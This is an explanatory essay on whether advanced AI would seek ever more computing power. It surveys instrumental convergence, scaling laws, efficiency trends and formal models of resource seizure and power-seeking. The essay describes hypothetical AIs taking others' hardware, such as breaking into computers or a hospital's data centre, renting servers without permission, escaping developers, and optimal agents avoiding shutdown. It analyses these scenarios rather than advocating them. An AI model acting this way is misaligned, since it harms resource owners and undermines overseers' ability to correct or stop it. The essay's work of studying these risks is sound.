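# Whether advanced AI would seek ever more computing power, and what that means for competition over hardware

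## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Many researchers who study AI risk hold that a capable enough AI would try to get more computing power whatever its makers had built it to do, and would keep trying long after it had plenty. The usual illustration is a story by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In the version told in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis decides to consume the Earth so that it can build supercomputers that search for proofs more efficiently.

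The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and nobody has won the $1-million prize for proving it. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Anthropic has announced a paper, written by an unreleased version of its AI model Claude, that contains the first major advance by an AI on the distribution of primes but no progress on the hypothesis itself.

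Minsky's story is a thought experiment about a machine nobody has built, and it is not evidence that one would act this way. It assumes that the machine cares only about the proof, that it gives no weight to the downsides of pursuing it, and that no human can stop it. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the Earth may well survive. The story's origin is also a little uncertain. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits Minsky only with "possibly" starting the idea, and in that version the AI converts the whole solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged to compute.

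In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) write that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want the resources humans depend on. Their example, the Riemann hypothesis, is odd because a machine that wanted a proof would have little use for more computing power once it found one. The same essay also mentions calculating the decimals of pi, which never ends. It is not obvious that the two goals would lead a machine to seek the same amount of hardware.

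### Four claims in one

"An AI would want ever more computing power" bundles together four claims:

1. More computing power would help the AI achieve its goal.
2. Because it would help, the AI would try to get it.
3. The AI would go on trying without limit, however much it already had.
4. It would do so at the expense of the people or other systems that hold the hardware or need it.

Each of these can be false even if the ones above it are true, and the first can be false too. For example, a drug-discovery system waiting three weeks for cells to grow in a dish gains nothing from another thousand chips.

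In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes similar distinctions about power in general. He separates three claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's goals, and he hopes to receive a salary every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that very few people want to rule the world.

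Thorstad's strongest claim combines two things that can vary separately: how much computing power an AI wants, and whom it takes it from. An AI that needs only one more hour on a shared server does harm if it deletes somebody else's job to get it. An AI that would expand forever might not harm anyone if it pays the market price for every chip, or builds its own machines where nobody else has any use for the space. Someone who worries about the second AI needs an argument that it would at some point start taking computing power from others instead of buying it.

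### Compute, FLOP, training and inference

"Compute", used as a noun, means computing work or the hardware capacity to do it. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.7 takes one FLOP. A chip that runs at a rate of 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

AI developers use computing power in two main ways, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers before anyone uses it. For a language model, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next word in a vast body of text, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. Inference is running the trained model to produce something, such as an answer to a question or a page of computer code.

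Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 of the chips above for 100 days, using about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the trained model needs 10^14 FLOP to write a page, the same chips could then produce 10,000 pages a second. These figures are invented, and real chips fall short of their peak rate, but hardware that can train a model can afterwards run it on a very large scale. So an AI that gained more compute could use it to train a better successor or to do more of what it can already do.

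### Goals and drives

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so getting more of each becomes an instrumental goal. A robot whose only final goal was to find new antibiotics would not need chess books but could use the same computing power.

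That overlap is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. In the standard definition, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad disputes the assumption behind "implying", which is that agents will tend to pursue what is useful to them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), from Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, makes the same assumption when it says that if more resources help you play better chess, "then you should try to get more resources". This is sound advice for an agent that cares only about chess, but it is weaker as a prediction about an agent that also cares about other things.

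Omohundro (2008) calls these shared instrumental goals "drives", which he defines in *The Basic AI Drives* as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word is misleading because nothing in that definition involves a craving. Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist, and he uses tax returns as an example. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file one, since not filing brings trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. They have a "drive" to do their taxes in Omohundro's sense, although nobody would say so in ordinary speech.

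The definition includes an important condition, "unless explicitly counteracted". On Omohundro's account, the chess robot would break into other people's computers for extra processing power because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Its designers could add a goal that does, and he recommends roughly this. An argument that a drive exists is therefore about what happens when nothing outweighs the drive, and it does not settle whether something will outweigh it in a particular AI.

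Some critics object to the word "want" altogether. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The blogger notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that an AI must have desires of its own, only that one can reason about it as if it did. On this reading, "the AI wants compute" is a prediction that the system will, across many situations, choose actions that lead to its having more compute. That prediction can be true even if the machine feels nothing, but it can be false of a very capable machine whose behaviour does not consistently serve any goal. Thorstad also remarks in passing that many arguments on this topic assume that AI agents have goals and optimize for them, which may not be obvious.

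### Marginal value

The marginal value of compute is how much one more unit would help an agent achieve its goal. Whether the agent should get more compute depends on this marginal value, not on the total value of the compute it already has.

Suppose a machine is looking for a proof, and each computer it adds halves the remaining chance of failure. With n computers its chance of success is 1 − (1/2)^n, and the nth computer adds (1/2)^n. The first adds 50 percentage points, the second adds 25, and the tenth adds about a tenth of one point. More compute always helps in this example. But suppose the machine must also give up something for each computer that it values as much as one percentage point of success. The sixth computer adds about 1.6 points and the seventh only about 0.8, so the machine stops at six. This is its stopping point, the amount at which one more unit is worth no more to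 the agent than what it must give up to get it. If the machine had to give up only a tenth as much for each computer, the stopping point would rise only to nine, and if it had to give up nothing, there would be no stopping point.

So an agent could always benefit from more computing power and still stop acquiring it. Whether it stops depends on how fast the returns shrink, the price of the next unit, and how much buying it would set back the agent's other goals. The agent could also use its resources to make progress in other ways. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system shifts resources towards whichever of its parts would add most to the goal, until a little more spent on any part would add the same amount. Under this principle, a chess robot with a warehouse of chips and a poor library of openings should spend its next dollar on the library.

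### An AI's appetite and a company's demand

AI companies' large hardware purchases are not evidence that AI itself seeks computing power, though they are sometimes cited as such. Managers make these purchases because they expect to sell what the models produce or fear that a competitor will get ahead. They would order the same chips if the models had no goals at all.

Companies' purchases of computing power are some evidence that it is useful, since they would be unlikely to pay for more if it did not improve their products. But an AI with a different goal might or might not benefit from the same hardware.

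Evidence that an AI itself seeks compute has to come from its behaviour. The clearest case would be a system that tries to get more compute without being told to, because the compute would help it achieve its goal. Cloud software that requests extra servers when traffic rises does not qualify, because it is following a programmer's rule. Nor does an AI assistant that rents a server because its user asked for one. One way to sort such cases is to vary whether extra machines would help with the system's task. A system that requests them only when they would help is probably seeking them instrumentally, as a means to its goal. If it requests them either way, the cause is probably simpler, such as a fixed rule or a habit from training.

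### Who makes the strong claim and who doubts it

The strong claim is that an AI with nearly any goal would seek compute, or resources in general, without limit and at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come close to this claim, arguing that under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. They support this with a mathematical model but acknowledge that it settles the question only to the extent that such a simple model applies to reality. Bostrom holds that a very wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence with no serious rivals to acquire resources without limit. He also says that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to get resources or faces competitors of similar power, but people often omit these conditions when they cite him.

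In "Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could have many goals it can satisfy with few resources, but that a single goal it cannot fully satisfy would be enough to make it prefer to use everything that remains. *Prediction*, an online essay, applies the strong claim to compute. It argues that an AI with any goal that has no deadline would do best to make itself more intelligent first, perhaps for millions of years, and would turn the Earth into a giant computer along the way. A commenter replied that an AI that valued results now above results later might not wait, and the author conceded that the argument may then fail in some cases.

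Several early doubters accepted that AIs would have uses for resources but disputed that this would lead to harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite J. Storrs Hall, who suggested in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and Frank Tipler, who asserted in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Thorstad questions whether AIs would pursue resources just because they are useful. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish that AIs would do so on a catastrophic scale, which leaves open that they might.

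Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. Compute may be easier to compare than power, since anyone can count FLOP, though the count does not measure their value to the agent. Tarsney also finds that the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the claim is less useful for predicting the behavior of an AI that has to share its hardware with others than that of the machine in Minsky's story.

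## What more compute gives a capable AI

An AI could use more computing power to train a larger successor, think longer about one problem, run more copies of itself, run those copies faster, or carry out more experiments. Some of these uses would help it achieve its goal much more than others, and several stop helping unless something else improves at the same time.

### Larger training runs

Researchers know most about the returns to training. When developers train language models of one design with more and more compute, the error in predicting the next word falls along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the error by the same proportion:

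error = E + k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. Any error above E is reducible. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent a of about 0.05 for language models. They set E to zero, but later fits include it. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

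Later work has changed the curve. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a better balance lowered error for the same compute. The slope of the curve also depends on the model's design, a larger complication that Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI describes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In experiments he discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched an older design with 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If both curves continued unchanged to 10^23 FLOP, the gap would exceed 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so nobody has observed a gap of that size. Ho also credits better training data with much of the recent progress.

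The exponent of 0.05 describes one family of models in 2020, and an AI deciding whether to train a successor would need the scaling curve for its own design and data. Outsiders can't look up that curve for some kinds of training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that developers have published little about how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves with compute.

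A model can gain a new ability even if its next-word error falls by only 11%, because that error is an average over every word in a text, and most words are easy to predict. On a page of worked arithmetic, a model that learns to do the sums predicts better only in the few places where an answer appears, so its average error falls only slightly.

Tests also have thresholds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

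score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

In this formula, m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. If s is 4, a model half a unit below the difficulty scores 12%, and a model half a unit above it scores 88%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and at that rate they would cross this range in under two years. Ho and his coauthors also compared their scale with the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. A gain of 0.55 units corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

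More compute seems to account for a good deal of this. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same measure, and their estimate implies that ten times the training compute is associated with about 15 more points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The models behind the estimate differ in software as well as compute, so part of the 15 points may come from better software.

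### Longer reasoning, more copies and faster copies

An AI can also use compute to get more out of a model it already has. The model can write out more intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early "reasoning" models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to reach the same scores on maths and science tests.

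The value of many attempts depends on whether the AI can recognise a right answer. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, and a program can check proofs, then 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a correct proof, and 500 have a more than 99% chance. Without the checker, the AI has 500 candidate proofs, about five of them correct, and no way to tell which. More attempts also don't help if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces.

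More compute lets an AI run more copies of itself and so work on more problems at once. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as A × K / c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for inference and c is the compute that one copy needs. Doubling K doubles the number of copies, but it may not double the work done, because copies that work in parallel repeat each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If the rate of progress rises only with the square root of the number of copies, a hundred times as many copies make progress ten times as fast.

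Running more AI workers can't always make up for their lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard economic models of research imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, AI research consists of many interdependent tasks, and AI can do only some of them, so the tasks left to people limit total output. At his baseline settings, if AI can do half the tasks, an unlimited supply of AI workers raises research output to about six times what the human researchers would achieve alone. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. With no human researchers, the same formula gives zero output until AI can do every task. An AI that broke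 away from its developers with a large stock of chips but lacked one necessary skill might therefore get very little research out of them.

Better models may therefore be worth more than extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that a model one index point higher does as much research work as the weaker model would with 16% to 35% more inference compute. At 15 points for a tenfold larger training run, the larger run would be worth between 9 and 90 times the inference compute. The figures behind this range date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks and models. AIs might also get better at dividing up work. In an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave this out.

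When each step of a task needs the result of the step before, running an AI faster helps in a way that running more copies can't. Ten mathematicians can't prove a chain of ten dependent lemmas in the time one of them takes to prove a single lemma, but one mathematician who thinks ten times as fast can. The parts of a project that don't speed up limit the gain. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for outside results, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes it only about nine times as fast.

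### More experiments

For an AI that does AI research, experiments may be the largest use of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, meaning training that did not go directly into a public product, and 10% for final training runs.

Experiments take so much compute partly because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago review past advances and find that the largest took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Developers could not simply scale them up from small versions.

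Whitfill and Wu estimate the number of large-scale experiments a developer can run as x × R / T, where R is its research compute, T is the compute used to train its largest model, and x measures how far the developer can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. When T grows tenfold, R must grow tenfold to keep the number of experiments the same, unless the developer gets better at learning from small ones. An AI that trains ever larger successors would therefore need ever more compute for research as well.

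### Efficiency and the demand for hardware

All these uses need less compute as algorithms and data improve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Estimates for language models are higher. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. That minimum fell 16-fold per year at the median level and 60-fold per year in a weighted average.

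| Source | What got cheaper | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image classifier to a 2012 standard | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Training a language model to a given capability | 6× (main method) | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | The same, with all stages of training included | 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability that another model has reached | 20× (expected for the next year) | 2× to 200× |
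| Tadepalli | Running a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2× | not given |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and some of the estimates are based on only a few models. The MIRI figure also reflects how quickly developers can catch up, which is different from progress at the frontier. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This takes little compute, but it does not show anyone how to build a model better than the best existing one. An AI that was already ahead should therefore expect slower gains than 20-fold a year.

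If the same work takes less compute every year, an AI might want less hardware because the job needs less, or more because each chip achieves more. Either can happen with the same machine, depending on the price of a computer. The proof-seeking machine from the previous section stopped at six computers when each one halved the remaining chance of failure and cost the equivalent of one percentage point of success. If better software makes each computer do the work of two, the fourth computer adds 1.2 points and the fifth only 0.3, so the machine stops at four. But if each computer costs the equivalent of 60 points, the machine buys none with the old software, because the first would add only 50. With the new software, the first adds 75 points, so the machine buys one.

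Economists call it a rebound when greater efficiency leads to more use. Whether the rebound outweighs the saving depends on how much useful work remains. An AI that sells its work, or has many problems it can't yet afford to tackle, might respond to cheaper computing by buying more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic loop of this kind, in which higher output pays for further research.

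Companies have kept buying hardware while efficiency improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's AI chip capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that efficiency gains had contributed less to progress than added compute over the previous decade. The continued buying is weak evidence of a rebound, since companies had other reasons to buy. A better reason to expect one, at least in AI research, is that some software improvements help more at larger scale. If the transformer's advantage does grow with compute, inventing it made large training runs more valuable.

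### Whether AI labour can replace compute

If an AI could get the same results by thinking harder, it would have less reason to seek more hardware. Economists study this kind of trade-off with a formula for output from two inputs:

Y = (0.5L^r + 0.5C^r)^(1/r)

L is research labour, whether human or AI, C is the compute for experiments, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. Both inputs start at 1, so output Y is also 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If r is −1, the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, and output rises only to 1.8. Even infinite labour would raise it only to 2. If r is 0.5, the inputs are substitutes and output rises to 4.3, with no upper limit as labour grows.

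People usually cite this bottleneck as a reason AI progress might stall, but it also gives an AI a reason to want compute. In the same example, with labour at 10, doubling the compute raises output by 83% if r is −1 but only 21% if r is 0.5. The harder it is for thinking to replace experiments, the more an AI with plenty of thinking power would gain from another data centre.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which case holds, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to compute in response. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is above 1 when the inputs are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements. Their basic model gave 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. When they counted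 large-scale experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, and the staff figures did not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. Under that assumption, the number of large-scale experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

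Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no added compute or staff. In their model, it could if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return on research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at 6.5 on a capabilities index. The third is how much each point on that index increases research effort, which nobody has measured well. Given the first two values, each point must add at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude after a 16-point rise, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been growing.

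On these rough numbers, AI progress still depends on more hardware or more people. In a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. Companies are also changing how they use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, though it is unclear how small the share was at the start.

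Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He finds that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if AI learns new tasks fast enough and also becomes more efficient to run fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not a probability because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. In his formula, doubling the number of chips supplies as much AI labour as doubling the efficiency with which they run AI, so more hardware would relieve the more likely bottleneck.

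Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether software improvements alone could make AI extremely powerful very quickly, despite limits on hardware. If they could, an AI would have less need to acquire chips early on. It would still benefit from having more later, since twice the chips would run twice as many copies of the improved system.

### The energy objection

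Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy limits would stop an AI well before it reached superintelligence. Current types of chips use orders of magnitude more energy than a brain for comparable work. A superintelligence would also have to outdo a large population of brains, because societies advance through many people working together. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialized nations have available.

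The argument depends on how much computing a given ability requires, and so far that has been falling quickly. If the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level keeps falling 3.2-fold a year, it will drop a thousandfold in about six years, even without better chips. However, this rate comes from a single science test that models can already do, and it may not hold for abilities that no model has yet. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence is physically possible without much energy, though knowing this is not enough to build an equally efficient machine.

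Stiefel and Coggan also set a high bar by asking what it would take to surpass a whole population. An AI with a much narrower advantage could be very useful to its owner, or dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model, running on existing hardware, made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026.

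Energy matters more today as a limit on how fast compute can grow. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the things that could hold back growth, and they report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI that wanted more chips would also have to find electricity and a site for them, and those costs would reduce how much compute was worth acquiring.

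## Whether an AI would seek compute because it is useful

An AI that would gain from more chips, even after paying for the electricity and the site, might still do nothing to get them. A spreadsheet program would run faster on a better computer, but it never tries to obtain one. The argument that a capable AI would behave differently assumes that it compares the plans open to it and picks the one it expects to serve its goal best. If that plan includes getting more compute, the AI will try to get it.

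### The chess robot and the convergence thesis

Suppose Omohundro's chess robot has time for 100 games and wins 60% of them on its present hardware. It could instead spend the time of ten games getting access to a larger computer, on which it would win 80%. It would then win 72 of the remaining 90 games, so it should get the computer first. If getting access took as long as 30 games, the robot would win only 56 and should keep its present hardware. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how the goal of winning chess games can lead a robot to seek more computing power.

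A robot would also win more games by getting the larger computer early. If it waited until it had played 50 games, it would win 62 in total, ten fewer than if it had the larger computer from the start. Omohundro expects such systems to acquire resources early, because they can then use the resources for longer and keep others from using them first. He also expects them to explore to find unclaimed resources. They would improve their own algorithms as well, since a better algorithm has to be developed only once and helps in every later game.

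Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends this reasoning from chess to almost any final goal. He offers it as a way to predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its final goal. The prediction should work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

Bostrom thinks some agents may not want more thinking power. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and an agent may prefer less intelligence if thinking takes up time and storage. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI that controls the heating in a greenhouse may similarly need less thinking power once it has learned how the building heats and cools.

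The case for acquiring resources often relies on the idea that having more of them can't hurt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the conditions under which this is true. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an AI now and Π₂ the set open to it with more resources. If Π₂ includes every plan in Π₁, and each old plan is still available and worth as much as before, then

best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁

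If more resources only add to an AI's options, the AI can't end up worse off, because it can always ignore the new ones. But it may gain nothing, and in practice getting resources also takes time, changes the AI's surroundings and may provoke a response. An AI that rents servers without permission may lose the ones it already had when its operators find out.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

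Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would take resources from a place it does not care about. They divide the universe into n regions, each of which is in some state s. At every step the agent acts in each region. It has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. At the end, the agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores:

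U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the plan with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ, the utility it gets from that region, is the same in every state. For example, an AI that cares only about mathematics might be indifferent to a desert valley and would act there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that produces at least one new resource and may need resources to start, but does not use them up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects such as building solar panels, which later return the energy used to build them. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

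Their Theorem 2 concerns a region i to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for a better plan b elsewhere, so that

U(b) > u

Suppose also that the lunch needs only resources that plan b leaves free. Then every optimal plan takes some new resource from region i. This is because a plan that takes nothing from region i scores at most u elsewhere, plus a fixed amount for region i, while a plan that includes the lunch scores more than u elsewhere, plus the same fixed amount.

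Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about region i to a limited extent. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and worst scores the agent could give that region. The result still holds if

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

Suppose using a hospital's data centre would raise an AI's score from 10 to 14. If harm to the hospital could lower that score by at most 3, the gain outweighs any possible loss, and the AI takes something from the data centre. If the harm could lower it by 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI's choice depends on how much harm the taking would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this result a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. It also allows for Thorstad's reason for not robbing banks, since an agent that cares enough about the people it would harm may leave their resources alone.

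Both theorems have a weak conclusion, which an AI would satisfy by borrowing one idle processor for an hour, since it would have taken a resource from the region. It would take everything only if taking each additional resource were also worthwhile. The word "cheap" also excludes cases where taking resources causes a lasting loss, such as a fight with their owner. In the model, the agent trades when trade would get it more than force.

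### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent's score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose the agent values the first region, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to the second, which starts as 0110. If it leaves the second region alone, it can get energy only from the first, so the best it can do is burn two of those bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the second region, it gets four units of energy and can turn all four zeros in the first region into 1s.

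| Plan | First region at the end | Second region at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the second region alone | XX11 | 0110 | 2 |
| Burn the second region | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |

Even if the agent also cares about the second region, it may not leave that region intact. If each 1 there counts for 0.6, the agent's best plan is to burn the second region's two zeros and one bit of the first. It finishes with three 1s in the first region and two in the second, for a score of 4.2. If the second region had started as 1111, the agent would have left it alone and scored 4.4. The agent spares only the parts of the region that are already as it wants them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in such a region would be unlikely to get what they want, because human preferences are complicated and do not depend on the agent's.

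In the first example, the agent burns the whole second region because it has exactly four zeros to change and four bits to burn. With ten such worthless regions, it would need only four of the forty bits, and burning the others would add nothing to its score. So the agent in the toy world strips everything only when it has enough uses for the energy. It also loses nothing by burning, and nobody in the toy world can object.

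Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the real Earth would be worth stripping for resources. In reply to Tipler's argument about abundant resources, they say an agent could take resources both in space and on Earth, unless taking those on Earth used up more than it yielded. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, an average of 116 watts. That is a reason to expect an indifferent agent to want the land, unless someone could make taking it require a lot of resources. It is a weaker reason to expect the agent to want compute, because it would still need chips to use the energy.

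### A planner that has no need to think

The model has a larger gap when applied to compute, because its agent always finds the best plan, however many plans there are, without using any resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this assumes the agent is more or less omniscient. Such an agent might want energy to act with, but it would have no use for compute to think with. If it were given the same task as Minsky's machine, proving the Riemann hypothesis, it would not need to turn the Earth into supercomputers, because it would already know whether a proof existed and what it was.

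Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave the study of agents with limited reasoning ability to future work, but they suggest that such agents might have an incentive to acquire computing power. They mention a stopgap in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often if it obtains certain resources. They call fixes of this kind somewhat ad hoc. This one assumes that compute is valuable by writing that value into the rules.

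A more realistic model would have to include both a poor reasoner's greater gain from extra compute and its lower chance of finding a workable way to get it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a sufficiently powerful system would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they concede that their model can't show when a limited system would start to do so. The AIs most likely to find a way to get more hardware may therefore be those that already reason well. Whether they would still want much more depends on how much further thinking would help them, which the model doesn't include.

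### What optimal policies tend to do

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) counted how many possible goals would make it best to seek power, rather than following one agent with one goal. They used a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

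They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

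To find out what agents "tend" to do, Turner and his coauthors take a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up in room A, in room B or shut down, and its goal gives these outcomes 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. Shutdown gets the most points in only two of the six possible orders, so a patient agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms and a different number of points for each outcome, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders.

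Their main theorem generalizes this count for very patient agents. Suppose the set of long-run outcomes that one choice can lead to contains a copy of another choice's set, after some relabelling of the states. Then at least as many of the reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring.

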